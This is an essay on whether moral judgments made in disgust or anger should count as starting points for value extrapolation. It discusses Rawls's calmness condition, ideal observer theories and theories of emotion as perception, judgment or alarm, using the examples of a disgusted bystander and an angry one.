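# Disgust, Anger and Other Emotional Moral Judgments in Value Extrapolation

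## What value extrapolation is and why emotional judgments are a problem for it

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out, from what a person or group values now, what they would value if they knew more and reflected more carefully. Moral philosophers have used versions of the idea to define what is good for someone, and some AI researchers have proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the extrapolated values rather than on what people ask for. Any such procedure has to start from people's existing judgments, many of which they make while disgusted, angry or afraid. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts against those judgments.

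Tom sees two men kissing in a park, feels disgust, and judges that what they are doing is wrong. Ruth hears that a restaurant owner has withheld a month's wages from a dishwasher. She is furious and judges that the owner's action is wrong. Ruth has never met the dishwasher and has no money at stake, so self-interest does not explain her judgment. Many people would accept Ruth's judgment and reject Tom's, but Tom and Ruth have much the same experience, a strong feeling accompanied by a confident judgment.

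### Where extrapolation starts

The easiest extrapolations correct a mistake about facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A anyway has not really helped him. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to humanity as a whole, proposing an AI that would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists the main directions of change as knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing and controlling oneself better. Better self-knowledge can reveal the emotions behind a moral judgment. In the article's example, someone campaigns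 to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of goodness of heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue against simply giving an AI the values people have now, because those values contradict one another, owe much to accidents of evolution and culture, and include desires people would rather not have, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. An AI that treated present values as final would also stop moral progress at the point when someone wrote them into it. Muehlhauser and Helm would instead use the values people would hold if they knew more, if their desires were closer to the ones they wish they had, and if those desires were formed by processes they approve of.

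They try to get from present values to these better ones through reflective equilibrium, a method that the political philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We adjust particular judgments and general principles to each other until they agree. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, trace the method partly to Nelson Goodman's account of logic, on which we amend a rule when it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend. Ruth can do the same with her moral views. Suppose she is drawn to the principle that an employer may do anything the contract permits, and then learns that the dishwasher signed a contract letting the owner hold back pay at will. She cannot keep both the principle and her judgment that the owner did wrong. She might drop the principle, narrow it to exclude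 contracts that people sign out of desperation, or decide that the owner did nothing wrong after all. Wide reflective equilibrium, the version Rawls endorsed, also takes into account arguments for and against rival principles, and theories from psychology, economics and other fields. She can revise any of these views, including the judgments she started with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents Rawls's view as the mainstream one. On this view, reflection should begin from considered judgments, which are moral judgments a person makes when the usual causes of error are absent. The person must be capable of judging well (reasonably well informed, for instance), must be in suitable circumstances, and must want to reach the right decision and not stand to gain from a particular one. Suitable circumstances exclude being scared or upset, a requirement we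 can call the calmness condition. David Lewis was more permissive. He counted both intuitions and philosophical theories as opinions, and thought the philosopher's goal was to bring them all into equilibrium. His view would admit both Tom's judgment and Ruth's, while a literal reading of the calmness condition would exclude them.

### Three starting points from two judgments

If we exclude both judgments, Tom begins to reflect with no verdict on the kiss. He then judges it by his calmer opinions, perhaps including the opinion that adults may choose their own partners, and may well conclude that the men did nothing wrong. This looks like a gain, but the same rule also removes Ruth's verdict on the wages. She may recover it from calm beliefs about promises and fair dealing. However, if her firmest calm belief is the one about contracts, perhaps none of her remaining judgments will conflict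 with it in the dishwasher's case, and she could reach an equilibrium in which the owner acted permissibly.

If both verdicts are included, Ruth can set hers against the contract principle, but Tom can use his as well. If disgust has made him sure of it, he may adopt a principle that fits it, such as that unnatural acts are wrong, and then apply that principle to people who have never disgusted him. Kauppinen and Hirvelä discuss the general worry under the name "Garbage In, Garbage Out". The outcome of reflection depends on the intuitions it starts from, so if those intuitions depend on factors unrelated to moral truth, the outcome lacks justification too. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that people can use psychology to find out what distorts their judgments, and then revise them. Kauppinen and Hirvelä grant this for people who are aware of the distortion. But someone who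 is unaware of it can follow many versions of the method faultlessly and still rely on judgments that result from disgust.

Keeping Ruth's judgment and dropping Tom's requires a reason for treating them differently. The reason can't be that the kiss was not wrong, because that assumes the conclusion, and Tom could just as easily assume his own. Some circularity may be unavoidable. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out, anyone who claims that an influence on judgment has nothing to do with moral truth is already relying on a normative premise. But a premise about a kind of influence assumes less of what is in dispute than a verdict on the case itself. A usable rule would have to separate Tom from Ruth by something other than their verdicts, such as what caused the emotion or how often emotions of that kind lead to wrong judgments.

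### What causes the emotion, and how long it lasts

Psychologists who study decisions already distinguish integral emotions, which come from the thing being judged, from incidental emotions, which come from something unrelated. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a walk through a park on a sunny day, ice cream in hand, when a charity collector holds out a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. The feeling the photograph produces is integral to the decision whether to give. The good mood from the weather is incidental, but it may still affect the decision because people can mistake a mood for a reaction to whatever they are considering. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, cites evidence that anger also carries over, leading people to blame individuals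 who had nothing to do with its source. The review adds that such carryover typically happens without awareness.

Incidental emotions are the easy cases. If Tom's disgust had come from the smell of the park's bins, or Ruth's anger from a parking fine, there would be no reason to think the feeling had any bearing on kissing or on wages. But the kiss itself disgusted Tom, and the withheld pay angered Ruth. Both emotions are integral, so a rule against incidental emotion does not help us choose between them.

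An integral emotion can also be unreliable even when it has the right cause. Lerner and colleagues give the example of someone who is afraid to fly and drives instead, although driving the same distance carries a much higher risk of death. The fear is about flying, yet it leads to a worse decision. In the interview *Jennifer Lerner on Emotions and Decision Making*, Lerner describes integral emotions as "normatively relevant" to the decision and a rational input to it. That description is natural for her example, an investor's anxiety over a volatile stock, but applied to Tom, it would settle by definition whether his disgust has any bearing on right and wrong, which is the point in dispute. It seems better to define integral emotion by its cause alone and leave its relevance open.

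According to Västfjäll and colleagues, integral and incidental affect often occur together and jointly determine a person's total reaction. Ruth's fury may be mostly about the wages and partly about a parking fine. Her anger then has a proper object, but its strength is a poor measure of how badly the owner behaved.

Duration matters as well. Tom's disgust in the park lasts a few minutes, but he may also have a settled disposition to feel disgust whenever he sees or imagines men kissing, which he still has at breakfast when he feels nothing in particular. Västfjäll and colleagues report a similar distinction from earlier research, between episodic reactions, which arise in a particular setting, and chronic ones, which are enduring reactions to a specific target. The calmness condition, taken literally, applies only to the episode. If someone asks Tom over breakfast whether men may kiss in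 the park, he can calmly reply that it is wrong, based only on his disposition. Ruth will probably still condemn the owner next week, too. Waiting for people to calm down may guard against exaggeration and overlooked facts, but it does not give a starting point free of emotion.

### Three roles for a judgment

Whether an emotion discredits a judgment also depends on how we use the judgment. We might treat it as evidence of what is right or of what the person values. Or we might treat the attitude behind it as part of what the person values, in which case an extrapolation that left out that attitude would no longer describe that person.

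Tom's judgment is evidence of what is right only if his disgust tends to respond to wrongdoing, and the same is true of Ruth's judgment and her anger. The origin of a judgment therefore matters a great deal when it is used as evidence. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of Oona, who is trying to decide what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that the current American economic system is unjust, but sets the belief aside when she realises that she might hold it only because she envies the superrich or doesn't understand how the system works.

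Someone who wanted to know what Oona values would be wrong to set aside her resentment of great wealth, because it is part of her outlook whether or not it comes from envy. Rawls once described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and Kauppinen and Hirvelä take his remarks from that period to suggest that the aim is to understand what people are really committed to, not what they should be committed to. Most later writers have ignored that aim and treated the method as a way of justifying beliefs. If the aim is to describe what people are committed to, emotions can be very good evidence. Ruth might tell an interviewer that she has no opinions about employment, but her fury would show that she cares whether people get paid for their work. Tom's disgust shows an aversion just as clearly, even if it shows nothing about the two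 men.

The third possibility is that the emotion is part of the value. It is hard to see how Ruth could care about the treatment of workers and feel nothing when an employer cheats one. If caring is partly a readiness to be angry, an extrapolation that removed her anger would change her values instead of clarifying them. Tom could say the same of his disgust. But people do not want to keep all their feelings and desires. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but he also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill and hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred would want because "we may want things we don't want to want." If Tom is embarrassed by his disgust, his case resembles Fred's. If he is proud of it, his wishes about his own desires give no reason to remove it, and any reason to remove it would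 have to come from elsewhere, such as new facts or arguments.

So an emotion may count in one role but not in another. Tom might accept that disgust is no guide to wrongdoing and withdraw his verdict, but still prefer not to watch. An extrapolation should then drop the moral objection, though it might keep the preference as a minor fact about Tom's comfort. Ruth might wish she were a less angry person but still believe, correctly, that the owner did wrong. She would then be rejecting her anger but keeping what she learned from it. An incidental emotion, such as disgust at a smell, counts in no role, because it is not evidence about the morality of kissing or about Tom's attitude to it, and it isn't part of any value he holds.

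The difference between evidence of what is right and evidence of what a person values depends on what rightness is. Arbital describes a theory on which "What is right?" means, roughly, what an idealised version of oneself would want, given all the facts, all the arguments and perfect self-knowledge. On that theory, anything that reveals Ruth's deeper values is also indirect evidence of what she ought to call right. For someone who thinks the owner's conduct would be wrong whatever anybody wanted, the two kinds of evidence remain separate, and Ruth's values could be morally mistaken even if they were described perfectly.

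Whoever designs an extrapolation has to decide what to do with judgments that people make in disgust or anger. The designer can filter them out before reflection begins, give them less weight so that they give way more easily when they conflict with other judgments, or treat them like any other judgment and rely on reflection to find the mistakes. Disgust and anger may need different treatment. A judgment that is too unreliable to show what is morally wrong may still belong in an account of what the person cares about.

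## The calmness condition and the objections to it

Rawls's first published account of considered judgments, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), does not include the calmness condition found in his better-known account in *A Theory of Justice*. The earlier account also treats Tom's verdict on the kiss and Ruth's verdict on the withheld wages differently from the later one.

### Rawls's two lists

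In 1951 Rawls wanted principles for settling conflicts between people's interests. He proposed identifying competent judges, collecting the verdicts they reach under good conditions, and looking for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, be open to reasons, and know his own emotional leanings well enough to allow for them. He also needs what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge, which requires imagining each of the interests in conflict and considering it as carefully as if it were his own.

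The verdicts must meet seven further conditions. The judge must be safe from any consequences of the verdict and have nothing to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a chance to state their side. He must feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges must agree with it in similar cases. He must also reach it without consciously applying ethical principles, because a verdict derived from a principle cannot be used to test that principle.

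Calm is not on Rawls's list. He mentions fear only to explain why the judge should be protected from consequences, calling fear and partiality "recognized obstructions in the determination of justice". He even says it is immaterial whether emotional attitudes caused the judgments, since he aims to find principles that match the judgments.

Ruth's verdict fails this test only because she hasn't heard the restaurant owner's side. If he paid the dishwasher in advance, she should withdraw it. If he has no such explanation, her fury does not count against her. Tom has more trouble with sympathetic knowledge. He would have to give the two men's interest in showing affection the same care he gives his own, and he probably didn't do this in the few seconds before he condemned them. So the 1951 conditions can separate Tom from Ruth without mentioning emotion, but not reliably. Tom may insist that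 he has imagined the men's position and still thinks the kiss wrong, and if most competent judges of his time share his disgust, their agreement will make his verdict look stable.

*A Theory of Justice* has a shorter list, which *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) summarises as four conditions. The person must be calm, be disinterested, want to judge correctly, and either be confident of the judgment or hold it steadily over time. Rawls's reason is that in these circumstances "the more common excuses and explanations for making a mistake do not obtain". Being upset is a common excuse. A father who calls his daughter selfish during a quarrel may say the next day that he was upset, and she will probably take this as a retraction.

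The excuse shows less than Rawls needs, because being upset may explain many of our mistakes and still accompany many correct judgments. People also get upset when someone has really done wrong. To decide whether to discard the judgments people make when upset, we would need to know how often they are wrong and whether calm judgments about the same cases are wrong less often. In *Three assumptions of Rawlsian reflective equilibrium*, Terence Rajivan Edward reconstructs Rawls's argument as including the premise that judgments made when upset or frightened are likely to be erroneous or to reflect too much attention to one's own interests. The part about interests doesn't apply to Ruth, who has none at stake. Edward also doubts that self-interest always distorts judgment. He imagines a hostess who cuts a cake into equal slices because she must take the last one. She is thinking mainly about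 her own share, but she is right that equal slices are fair.

### The emotions of an ideal observer

Other philosophers have tried to describe a good moral judge by imagining an ideal one. On an ideal observer theory, as Jason Kawall explains, actions are right because such an observer would approve of them, and the observer does not merely detect existing rightness. Roderick Firth gave the best-known explicit defence of the theory in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

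Firth's requirement that the observer be "dispassionate" is narrower than a requirement to be calm. His observer cannot feel jealousy, self-love, personal hatred or other emotions directed at particular individuals as such. Suppose Ruth would be just as angry with any employer who did this to any worker. Firth's condition then allows her anger, although it would exclude it if she were angry only because she already disliked this owner. The condition also allows Tom's disgust, because any two men would have provoked it. It removes favouritism and grudges, but not prejudice against a whole class of people. If anything in Firth's description counts against Tom, it is the requirement to imagine vividly what the men's lives are like.

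The impartial spectator in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) has emotions. The spectator imagines being in the affected person's position and feels something in response, though less strongly than that person does. Smith admires victims who govern their resentment by the indignation a spectator would feel, not by their own rage. He therefore objects to excessive anger and to giving an injury extra importance because it is one's own, but he also thinks a person can resent an injury too little. On this view, Ruth's anger is appropriate if an impartial bystander could share it at the same strength.

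Neither Firth nor Smith, then, supports setting a judgment aside merely because the person who made it was upset. Among later versions of the theory, Jonathan Harrison's is stricter, stipulating a dispassionate being as the source of ideal moral reactions. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues instead that the observer must be passionate, because passion supplies a motive to act and keeps moral decisions within human reach. These are reasons to want an observer with feelings, but they don't show that the feelings make the observer more accurate.

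### A weak filter

Rechnitzer and Schmidt call the calmness condition part of a weak filter, which removes judgments with obvious sources of error. A strong filter would admit only judgments we already have positive reason to believe. A calm judgment has passed a minimal check, and Rawls never claims that it is likely to be true. Any justification it acquires comes later, from its place in a reflective equilibrium. Tom's calm statement over breakfast that men should not kiss in the park would pass the same check.

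Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) think the weakness is fatal. They imagine someone who calmly, confidently and disinterestedly judges that we are morally required to kill at random now and then. Rawls's conditions don't exclude this judgment, and they argue that the person could keep it by changing every other belief that conflicts with it. In science, by contrast, they think someone who began with baseless assumptions about fruit flies would end up correcting them by applying the best scientific methods. Kelly and McGrath conclude that reflection should start only from judgments that are already reasonable to some degree. But then we would need something other than reflective equilibrium to identify those judgments, and our conclusions would depend mostly on it.

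Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that wide reflective equilibrium requires much more than consistency. The person also has to consider the views of people she regards as equally well informed, and her final position must be at least as plausible as the alternatives. Arguments against random killing can appeal to human rights and the Golden Rule, while it is hard to think of even one argument in favor of random killing whose premises are all credible. They accept that if the judgment somehow met all these requirements, it would be reasonable for that person to hold.

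This is a good answer for random killing, which almost nobody favours. It is less reassuring about Tom, because many people agree with him and religious or philosophical traditions supply arguments for his view. A judgment that began in disgust may therefore have respectable support by the time he reflects on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the method still mostly reject a strong filter, because they think we should decide which beliefs are justified during reflection, when we can consider all the relevant theories.

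Rechnitzer and Schmidt eventually reject even a weak filter, but they describe several attractions of having one. A judgment with a disreputable source lowers the credibility of any system that includes it. Excluding such judgments also saves time, because fewer are left to examine, and makes it less likely that a biased one will lead the whole inquiry off course. Without a filter, Tom might spend months refining a theory of unnatural acts that he would never have considered if he had set aside his first reaction.

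The argument from time depends on how much time the people reflecting have. A hospital ethics committee with one afternoon has good reason to skip judgments that look unreliable. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what people would want if they had thought much longer than they have, so skipping such judgments is less necessary there. Rechnitzer and Schmidt leave open whether a filter is justified when time is very short, but think moral philosophers are not usually that short of time.

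### Should agitation count before reflection or during it?

Rechnitzer and Schmidt's main proposal is to admit the judgments that people make when upset, and to treat the upset as one consideration when deciding which judgments to revise. They say that emotions can give us reasons for moral judgments, though other considerations can defeat those reasons, and that emotions can also point to things we overlook or repress when composed, including injustices that people do not yet have the words to describe. If we exclude such a judgment at the start, we never find out whether reflection would have supported it, whereas we can still revise a mistaken judgment that we included. They add that we lose nothing by giving up the filter, because we can also consider any reason for distrusting agitated judgments during reflection.

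A defender of Rawls could answer that mistakes are easier to keep out than to remove, since Tom may fit his principles to his verdict without noticing that disgust influenced it. This is a strong objection to anyone who admits the verdict and then forgets how it arose. But Rechnitzer and Schmidt want to keep the judgment's origin under consideration throughout. If Tom records that he reached his verdict in disgust, he can later check whether his principle about unnatural acts has any support apart from that verdict.

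They also argue that a filter needs its own justification, which can only come from wider reflection that does not already use the filter. This matters because people disagree about which states of mind are trustworthy. Rawls seems to expect his readers to agree, but Edward's counterexample is Bertrand Russell's mystic, who believes that insight comes in states that most people would distrust. If we let everyone use the state of mind they trust most, Ruth might choose anger and Tom disgust, and people would begin from very different judgments and could end with different theories. If we instead require everyone to be calm, we need to give the mystic a reason. Rawls's defenders could look for one in psychology, but it would then be evidence about particular emotions and particular kinds of error, and it might not support a general rule against being upset.

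### People who are right but upset or unsure

Sem de Maagt objects in *Reflective Equilibrium and Moral Objectivity* (2017) that Rawls's conditions could exclude moral progress. In a passage that Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote, he imagines someone who thought homosexuality permissible when most people regarded it as a sin. That person may well have been hesitant, but de Maagt says we should not exclude such judgments "simply because people were upset or uncertain".

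The obvious reply is that we recognise the dissenter's judgment as progress only because we now agree with it. A rule that admits upset and hesitant judgments will also admit reactionary ones, including disgusted condemnations of homosexuality. That is true, but Rawls's conditions still fail in de Maagt's example. They would have excluded the doubtful dissenter's judgment and admitted those of the many people in such a society who would have condemned homosexuality calmly and with complete confidence.

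The example is better evidence against the confidence condition than against the calmness condition, because it describes a dissenter who hesitates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case of someone on the far right who is weakly drawn to equality and liberty. If he discards these attractions because he has little confidence in them, he is left with only his extreme views, although on reflection he might have found principles to support the better ones. An equally strong case against the calmness condition would need someone who can reach the right judgment only when upset.

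People who suffer an injustice come close to this. The dishwasher is probably angrier than Ruth, and he has a month's wages at stake, so *A Theory of Justice* gives two reasons to set his judgment aside. Kelly and McGrath illustrate the problem about interests with the judgment that a person of colour should not receive lesser consideration for being one. When a person of colour makes this judgment, it is closely tied to her own interests, and it would be absurd to disqualify it for that reason. In reply, Edward suggests that she begin from other cases, such as a university that fires a man called John-Peter for a tattoo that has nothing to do with his job. Principles that fit cases like this will also forbid discrimination by skin colour, and she has less of an interest in whether John-Peter keeps his job.

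Edward's method would often work. The dishwasher could start from the case of a customer who eats a meal and refuses to pay. But he needs a similar case that he already judges correctly and calmly, and he has to notice the similarity. His own complaint also counts for nothing until he has justified it by comparison with the customer. Rechnitzer and Schmidt suggest a more generous reading of Rawls, on which the dishwasher's judgment is disqualified only if he holds it purely because it benefits him. They then ask why even the immediate thought "I am being treated unfairly here" should have to pass a test before he may reflect on it, since he is supposed to find out by reflecting whether that thought is mere self-interest.

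### People whom objections make anxious

Edward (2022), in *Moral philosophy and problems of anxiety*, describes a different problem with the calmness condition. Someone with a moral system might stay calm after making one judgment that doesn't fit it, but become anxious when she makes a second. Under Rawls's condition, she should ignore the second judgment because she was anxious when she made it. She can dismiss every later counterexample in the same way, so only the first will ever count against her system. The condition therefore gives her system more protection against challenges that disturb her more.

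Suppose Ruth built her whole outlook on the principle that an employer may do whatever the contract permits. The dishwasher's case troubles her, and a second case, in which a cleaner's contract lets her employer cancel her holidays, makes her anxious about everything she has believed. The calmness condition then excludes the cleaner's case, so Ruth may treat the dishwasher's as an anomaly.

Part of the problem comes from overlooking when the anxiety began. If Ruth first judges that the cleaner has been wronged and becomes anxious only when she sees what this implies, the anxiety did not produce the judgment, and Rawls has no reason to exclude the judgment. This reply does not help someone who grows anxious as soon as she suspects that a case will be awkward. Edward considers advising her to calm down and look at the judgment again, or to ask someone she trusts, but she may be unable to calm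 down and may have nobody she trusts. He concludes that a decent person may sometimes have to do moral philosophy while anxious, and Rawls's condition gives her no guidance for doing it.

### Methods that make room for feeling

Martha Nussbaum's alternative, perceptive equilibrium, treats emotions as a way people perceive what they value. *The Role of Emotions and Literature in Public Deliberation* (Tienda Palop, 2015) describes it as a process in which people reflect, talk, mutually adjust their opinions and uncover what they really care about, all at the same time. As in reflective equilibrium, the participants look for coherence. But Nussbaum thinks that people who are asked for general principles often give answers that don't fully capture what they believe. They may have to explore their emotions before they know what they are trying to make coherent.

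Nussbaum recommends novels for this purpose because they can engage the reader's feelings about lives unlike her own while giving her some distance from her prejudices. Tom might learn more about the two men from a good novel about a couple like them than from another argument about unnatural acts. Rawls's competent judge of 1951 must similarly imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. But a skilful novelist can also make readers despise people who have done nothing to deserve it. Tienda Palop grants that a novel is always partial and tells one story among many. Nussbaum's safeguard is to select the texts carefully and compare several points of view, though how well this works depends heavily on who selects the texts.

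Michael DePaul and Catherine Elgin keep the name reflective equilibrium but give emotion a part in it. In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), DePaul argues that a person may need to improve her capacity for moral judgment through experience of life and art, as well as making her beliefs fit together. He allows for something like a conversion, after which she abandons the judgments she began with. Elgin, in *Considered Judgment* (1996), gives initial commitments more protection, arguing that we should not give them up without a reason. Her view would give both Ruth's verdict and Tom's some standing at first, while DePaul's would make it easier for Tom to abandon his. Neither view settles in advance which of the two feelings to trust, but both allow a feeling to start an inquiry that Rawls's condition would have prevented.

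### Calm review

We could perhaps compromise between discarding angry judgments and accepting them as they are by counting those that the person still holds after reviewing them calmly. Rawls's wording allows this, since he sets aside judgments "given when we are upset", and a person who repeats her verdict a week later may no longer be upset. One of his examples of a fixed point, in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), is Lincoln's remark "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong". Many abolitionists were furious about slavery, and it would be very odd if that disqualified a conviction they also held when calm. Tienda Palop describes a similar sequence, in which the emotion fades and calm deliberation follows, still taking into account what the emotion showed.

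A week later, Ruth has heard the owner's side, found no good explanation, and still thinks he acted wrongly, so her judgment meets the calmness condition. If her anger had really come from a parking fine, his behaviour would probably no longer seem so bad to her. Calm review is good at catching such spillover, and it also catches exaggeration, as when someone in a rage decides that the owner deserves to lose his restaurant.

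Tom's judgment passes too, since he repeats it calmly at breakfast. If repeating a verdict is enough to survive review, any settled prejudice will survive. We could also require the person to point to something about the case that supports the verdict and would matter to someone who didn't share the emotion. Ruth can point to a month of work without pay. Tom can say that the kiss was unnatural, but he may be unable to explain why that matters without returning to how it makes him feel. This version of the test works better, but we are now judging the quality of Tom's reasons much more than his mood.

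The test can also reject judgments that should be kept. Edward gives the example of someone who hears a strong argument for doing something, from a very skilled arguer, but feels uneasy and decides against it. He thinks that being receptive to such unease is part of ordinary decency, although the unease can easily be mistaken. If she waits until it has gone, she will have only the clever argument to go on. Edward's point is that a particular person may make some morally informative judgments only in a risky state of mind. He imagines Rawls replying that his theory of justice is adequate without such judgments. Edward disagrees, because the theory would forbid a government to spend money on treasures like the pyramids, however rich the country became. Even if he is wrong about the pyramids, Rawls's reply would show at most that one theory of social institutions doesn't need such judgments.

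So a reviewer should ask why a judgment has disappeared, as well as whether it has. Ruth has a reason to drop her verdict if she learns that the dishwasher received his wages early, but not if he is still unpaid and she has only stopped being angry because a month has passed and she no longer thinks about him.

### When calm is the problem

The restaurant owner has withheld wages before and is calm about doing it again. Rawls would exclude his judgment because he profits from it. But suppose a regular customer with nothing to gain hears about the dishwasher and says pleasantly that these things are usually more complicated than they look. The customer is clear-headed, disinterested and confident, but he may be calm only because he hasn't pictured what it is like to owe rent and have no wages.

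People can be calm because they have thought about a harm and come to terms with it, or because they have hardly thought about it. *A Theory of Justice* treats these alike, although the second kind of calm plausibly leads to mistakes about harms that happen far away or to unfamiliar people. Rawls's 1951 account handles this better, because the customer would lack the sympathetic knowledge it requires of a competent judge. But if he tried to acquire that knowledge as Rawls required, by considering the loss of a month's wages as if it were his own, he might well become upset, which is a state Rawls told us to distrust in 1971.

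The two demands are compatible if they apply at different times. The customer could first imagine the dishwasher's situation well enough to be disturbed by it, then judge after the disturbance has passed but before he forgets its cause. A similar sequence might help Tom, who could begin by imagining what the two men would lose if they had to hide their affection. This may not work, because some people imagine vividly and still judge badly. But an extrapolation that checks Ruth's verdict for the effects of anger should also check the customer's for the effects of indifference.

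## How an emotion could be evidence about value

Ruth and the customer who says pleasantly that these things are usually complicated know the same facts about the dishwasher's wages. If her anger is useful as evidence, it must do something for her that knowing those facts doesn't do for him. Philosophers compare emotions to perceptions, judgments, alarms and rules of thumb, and each comparison suggests a different explanation of what her anger might do.

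### When an emotion fits

An emotion can be evidence only if it can be correct or incorrect. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, explains this in terms of fittingness. Each type of emotion corresponds to an evaluative property, and an emotion is fitting if and only if its target, the thing it is about, has that property. Indignation is fitting if the deed is wrong, and admiration is fitting if the thing admired is excellent. Guilt is fitting if the deed was wrong and the person feeling it is culpable. A driver who hits a child through no fault of her own may feel terrible guilt, but it isn't fitting because she isn't culpable.

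Ruth's indignation is fitting if the owner acted wrongly, however upset she was. Tom's disgust is less direct evidence of wrongness. If any property makes disgust fitting, the obvious candidate is being disgusting, so even if Tom's disgust were fitting, he would need a further reason to call the kiss wrong.

People easily confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is good to feel it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call one form of this confusion the moralistic fallacy. As Vida Yao explains, they distinguish an emotion's moral propriety from its accuracy and warn against inferring one directly from the other. Suppose Ruth is at her sister's wedding when she hears about the wages, and she fumes through the reception. She is being unkind to her sister, but that doesn't make the owner innocent. A good reason to have an emotion doesn't always make it fitting, either. Kauppinen (2022),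 in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, imagines a dictator who will torture you unless you admire him, and who can detect pretence. You would have an excellent reason to want to admire him, but that wouldn't make him admirable.

Some complaints about angry judgments make this mistake. Rage may be ugly and bad for the person who feels it, but that doesn't show that its target did nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who calls Tom's disgust prejudiced may mean that it is unkind to the two men, or that he would feel it whatever they were like. Only the second criticism counts against the accuracy of his disgust.

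### Emotions as perceptions

Christine Tappolet thinks that emotions are perceptions of value. In *Précis de Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2018), she describes meeting an angry yak on a narrow alpine path. If nothing interferes, the fear consists in perceiving that the yak is fearsome. This fear is a response to the yak, and it supports the belief that the yak is fearsome.

She argues from the similarities between emotions and sense perception. Both have a felt quality, arise without our choosing them, and can be correct or incorrect. Both can also persist when we disbelieve them, as when the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them. On her view, people can also have an emotion without the matching concept, so a toddler could find a dog frightening before having any concept of the frightening.

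People do not normally need an argument to believe what they see. Tappolet holds that emotions similarly justify evaluative beliefs unless there is reason to think the reaction is inappropriate. Ruth's indignation could therefore justify her belief that the owner did wrong, even if she has not derived that belief from a principle. Kauppinen illustrates the appeal of this idea with the boxing match in Chaplin's *City Lights*. You can read that the scene is funny, but you have more direct access to its funniness when you watch it and laugh.

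The theory can look circular, because Tappolet holds that something is disgusting if and only if disgust towards it is correct, and that disgust is correct only if the thing is disgusting. But she explains separately how we find out whether something is disgusting. We start from our reactions, notice where they differ between people or from one occasion to another, and look for conditions that may have interfered with them. If Tom's neighbour sees the same kiss and feels no disgust, Tom has to consider what might explain the difference.

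In *Are Emotions Perceptions of Value?*, Dokic and Lemaire (2013) reject the comparison with perception. They argue that an emotion may feel as if it reveals a value even if the evaluation came from somewhere else. Tom may seem to notice something unnatural about the kiss because he learned years ago to call such things unnatural. If so, he may not be able to tell from the feeling alone whether he is discovering something or repeating what he learned.

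Pål-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, denies that emotions represent their objects. He treats them as ways people express their concerns and commitments, and thinks that whether an emotion fits depends on the outlook of the person who has it. If he is right, Ruth's fury is good evidence about what she values, but it doesn't help show whether the owner's conduct was wrong independently of her outlook.

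### Emotions as judgments

Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, defends a version of the ancient Stoic view that emotions are judgments. She begins with her mother's death. On the flight home to see her, Nussbaum was angry with the flight attendants for smiling as if everything were normal, but the anger quickly passed when she reflected that they had meant no offence. She argues that anger, unlike a gust of wind, is about something, and depends on how the angry person sees it and what she believes about it. Nussbaum thinks an angry person must believe that someone has willingly done significant damage to her or to something or someone close to her, and that it would be right to punish him.

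Ruth can check these beliefs separately. If a bank error held up the wages, the owner did not withhold them willingly, and Nussbaum would expect Ruth's anger to fade. The condition about closeness is harder to apply, since Ruth has never met the dishwasher. But Nussbaum thinks emotions concern whatever matters in a person's conception of a good life, and fair treatment of workers may be part of Ruth's.

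On this theory, Ruth's anger responds to her beliefs about the wages and presents the owner's action as a serious wrong, but it can't give her an additional reason to believe that the action was wrong. If the anger is her judgment that he did wrong, citing it in support of that judgment just repeats the judgment. The support must come from whatever led her to the judgment, such as the facts about the wages. Her anger would be just as well supported as a calm judgment with the same grounds.

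### Emotions as alarms and rules of thumb

Michael Brady thinks emotions have a different role, which is to make us look for evidence. In an example quoted by Szigeti (2022), in *The heuristics theory of emotions and moderate rationalism*, someone trying to fall asleep hears a noise downstairs and feels afraid. The fear makes her listen for other noises and try to think of harmless causes. For Brady, what she finds justifies her belief, and the fear itself isn't evidence of a burglar.

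Ruth's anger might similarly keep her thinking about the wages after the customer has changed the subject. It wouldn't justify a verdict on the owner, but it could lead her to find out whether he had paid the dishwasher in advance. Tom's disgust could also lead him to ask whether anyone was harmed or coerced. If he finds nothing wrong, the disgust gives him no reason to condemn the kiss. But an emotion may also bias the inquiry it starts. Brady's frightened sleeper considers harmless explanations, but an angry person may look only for more evidence of guilt.

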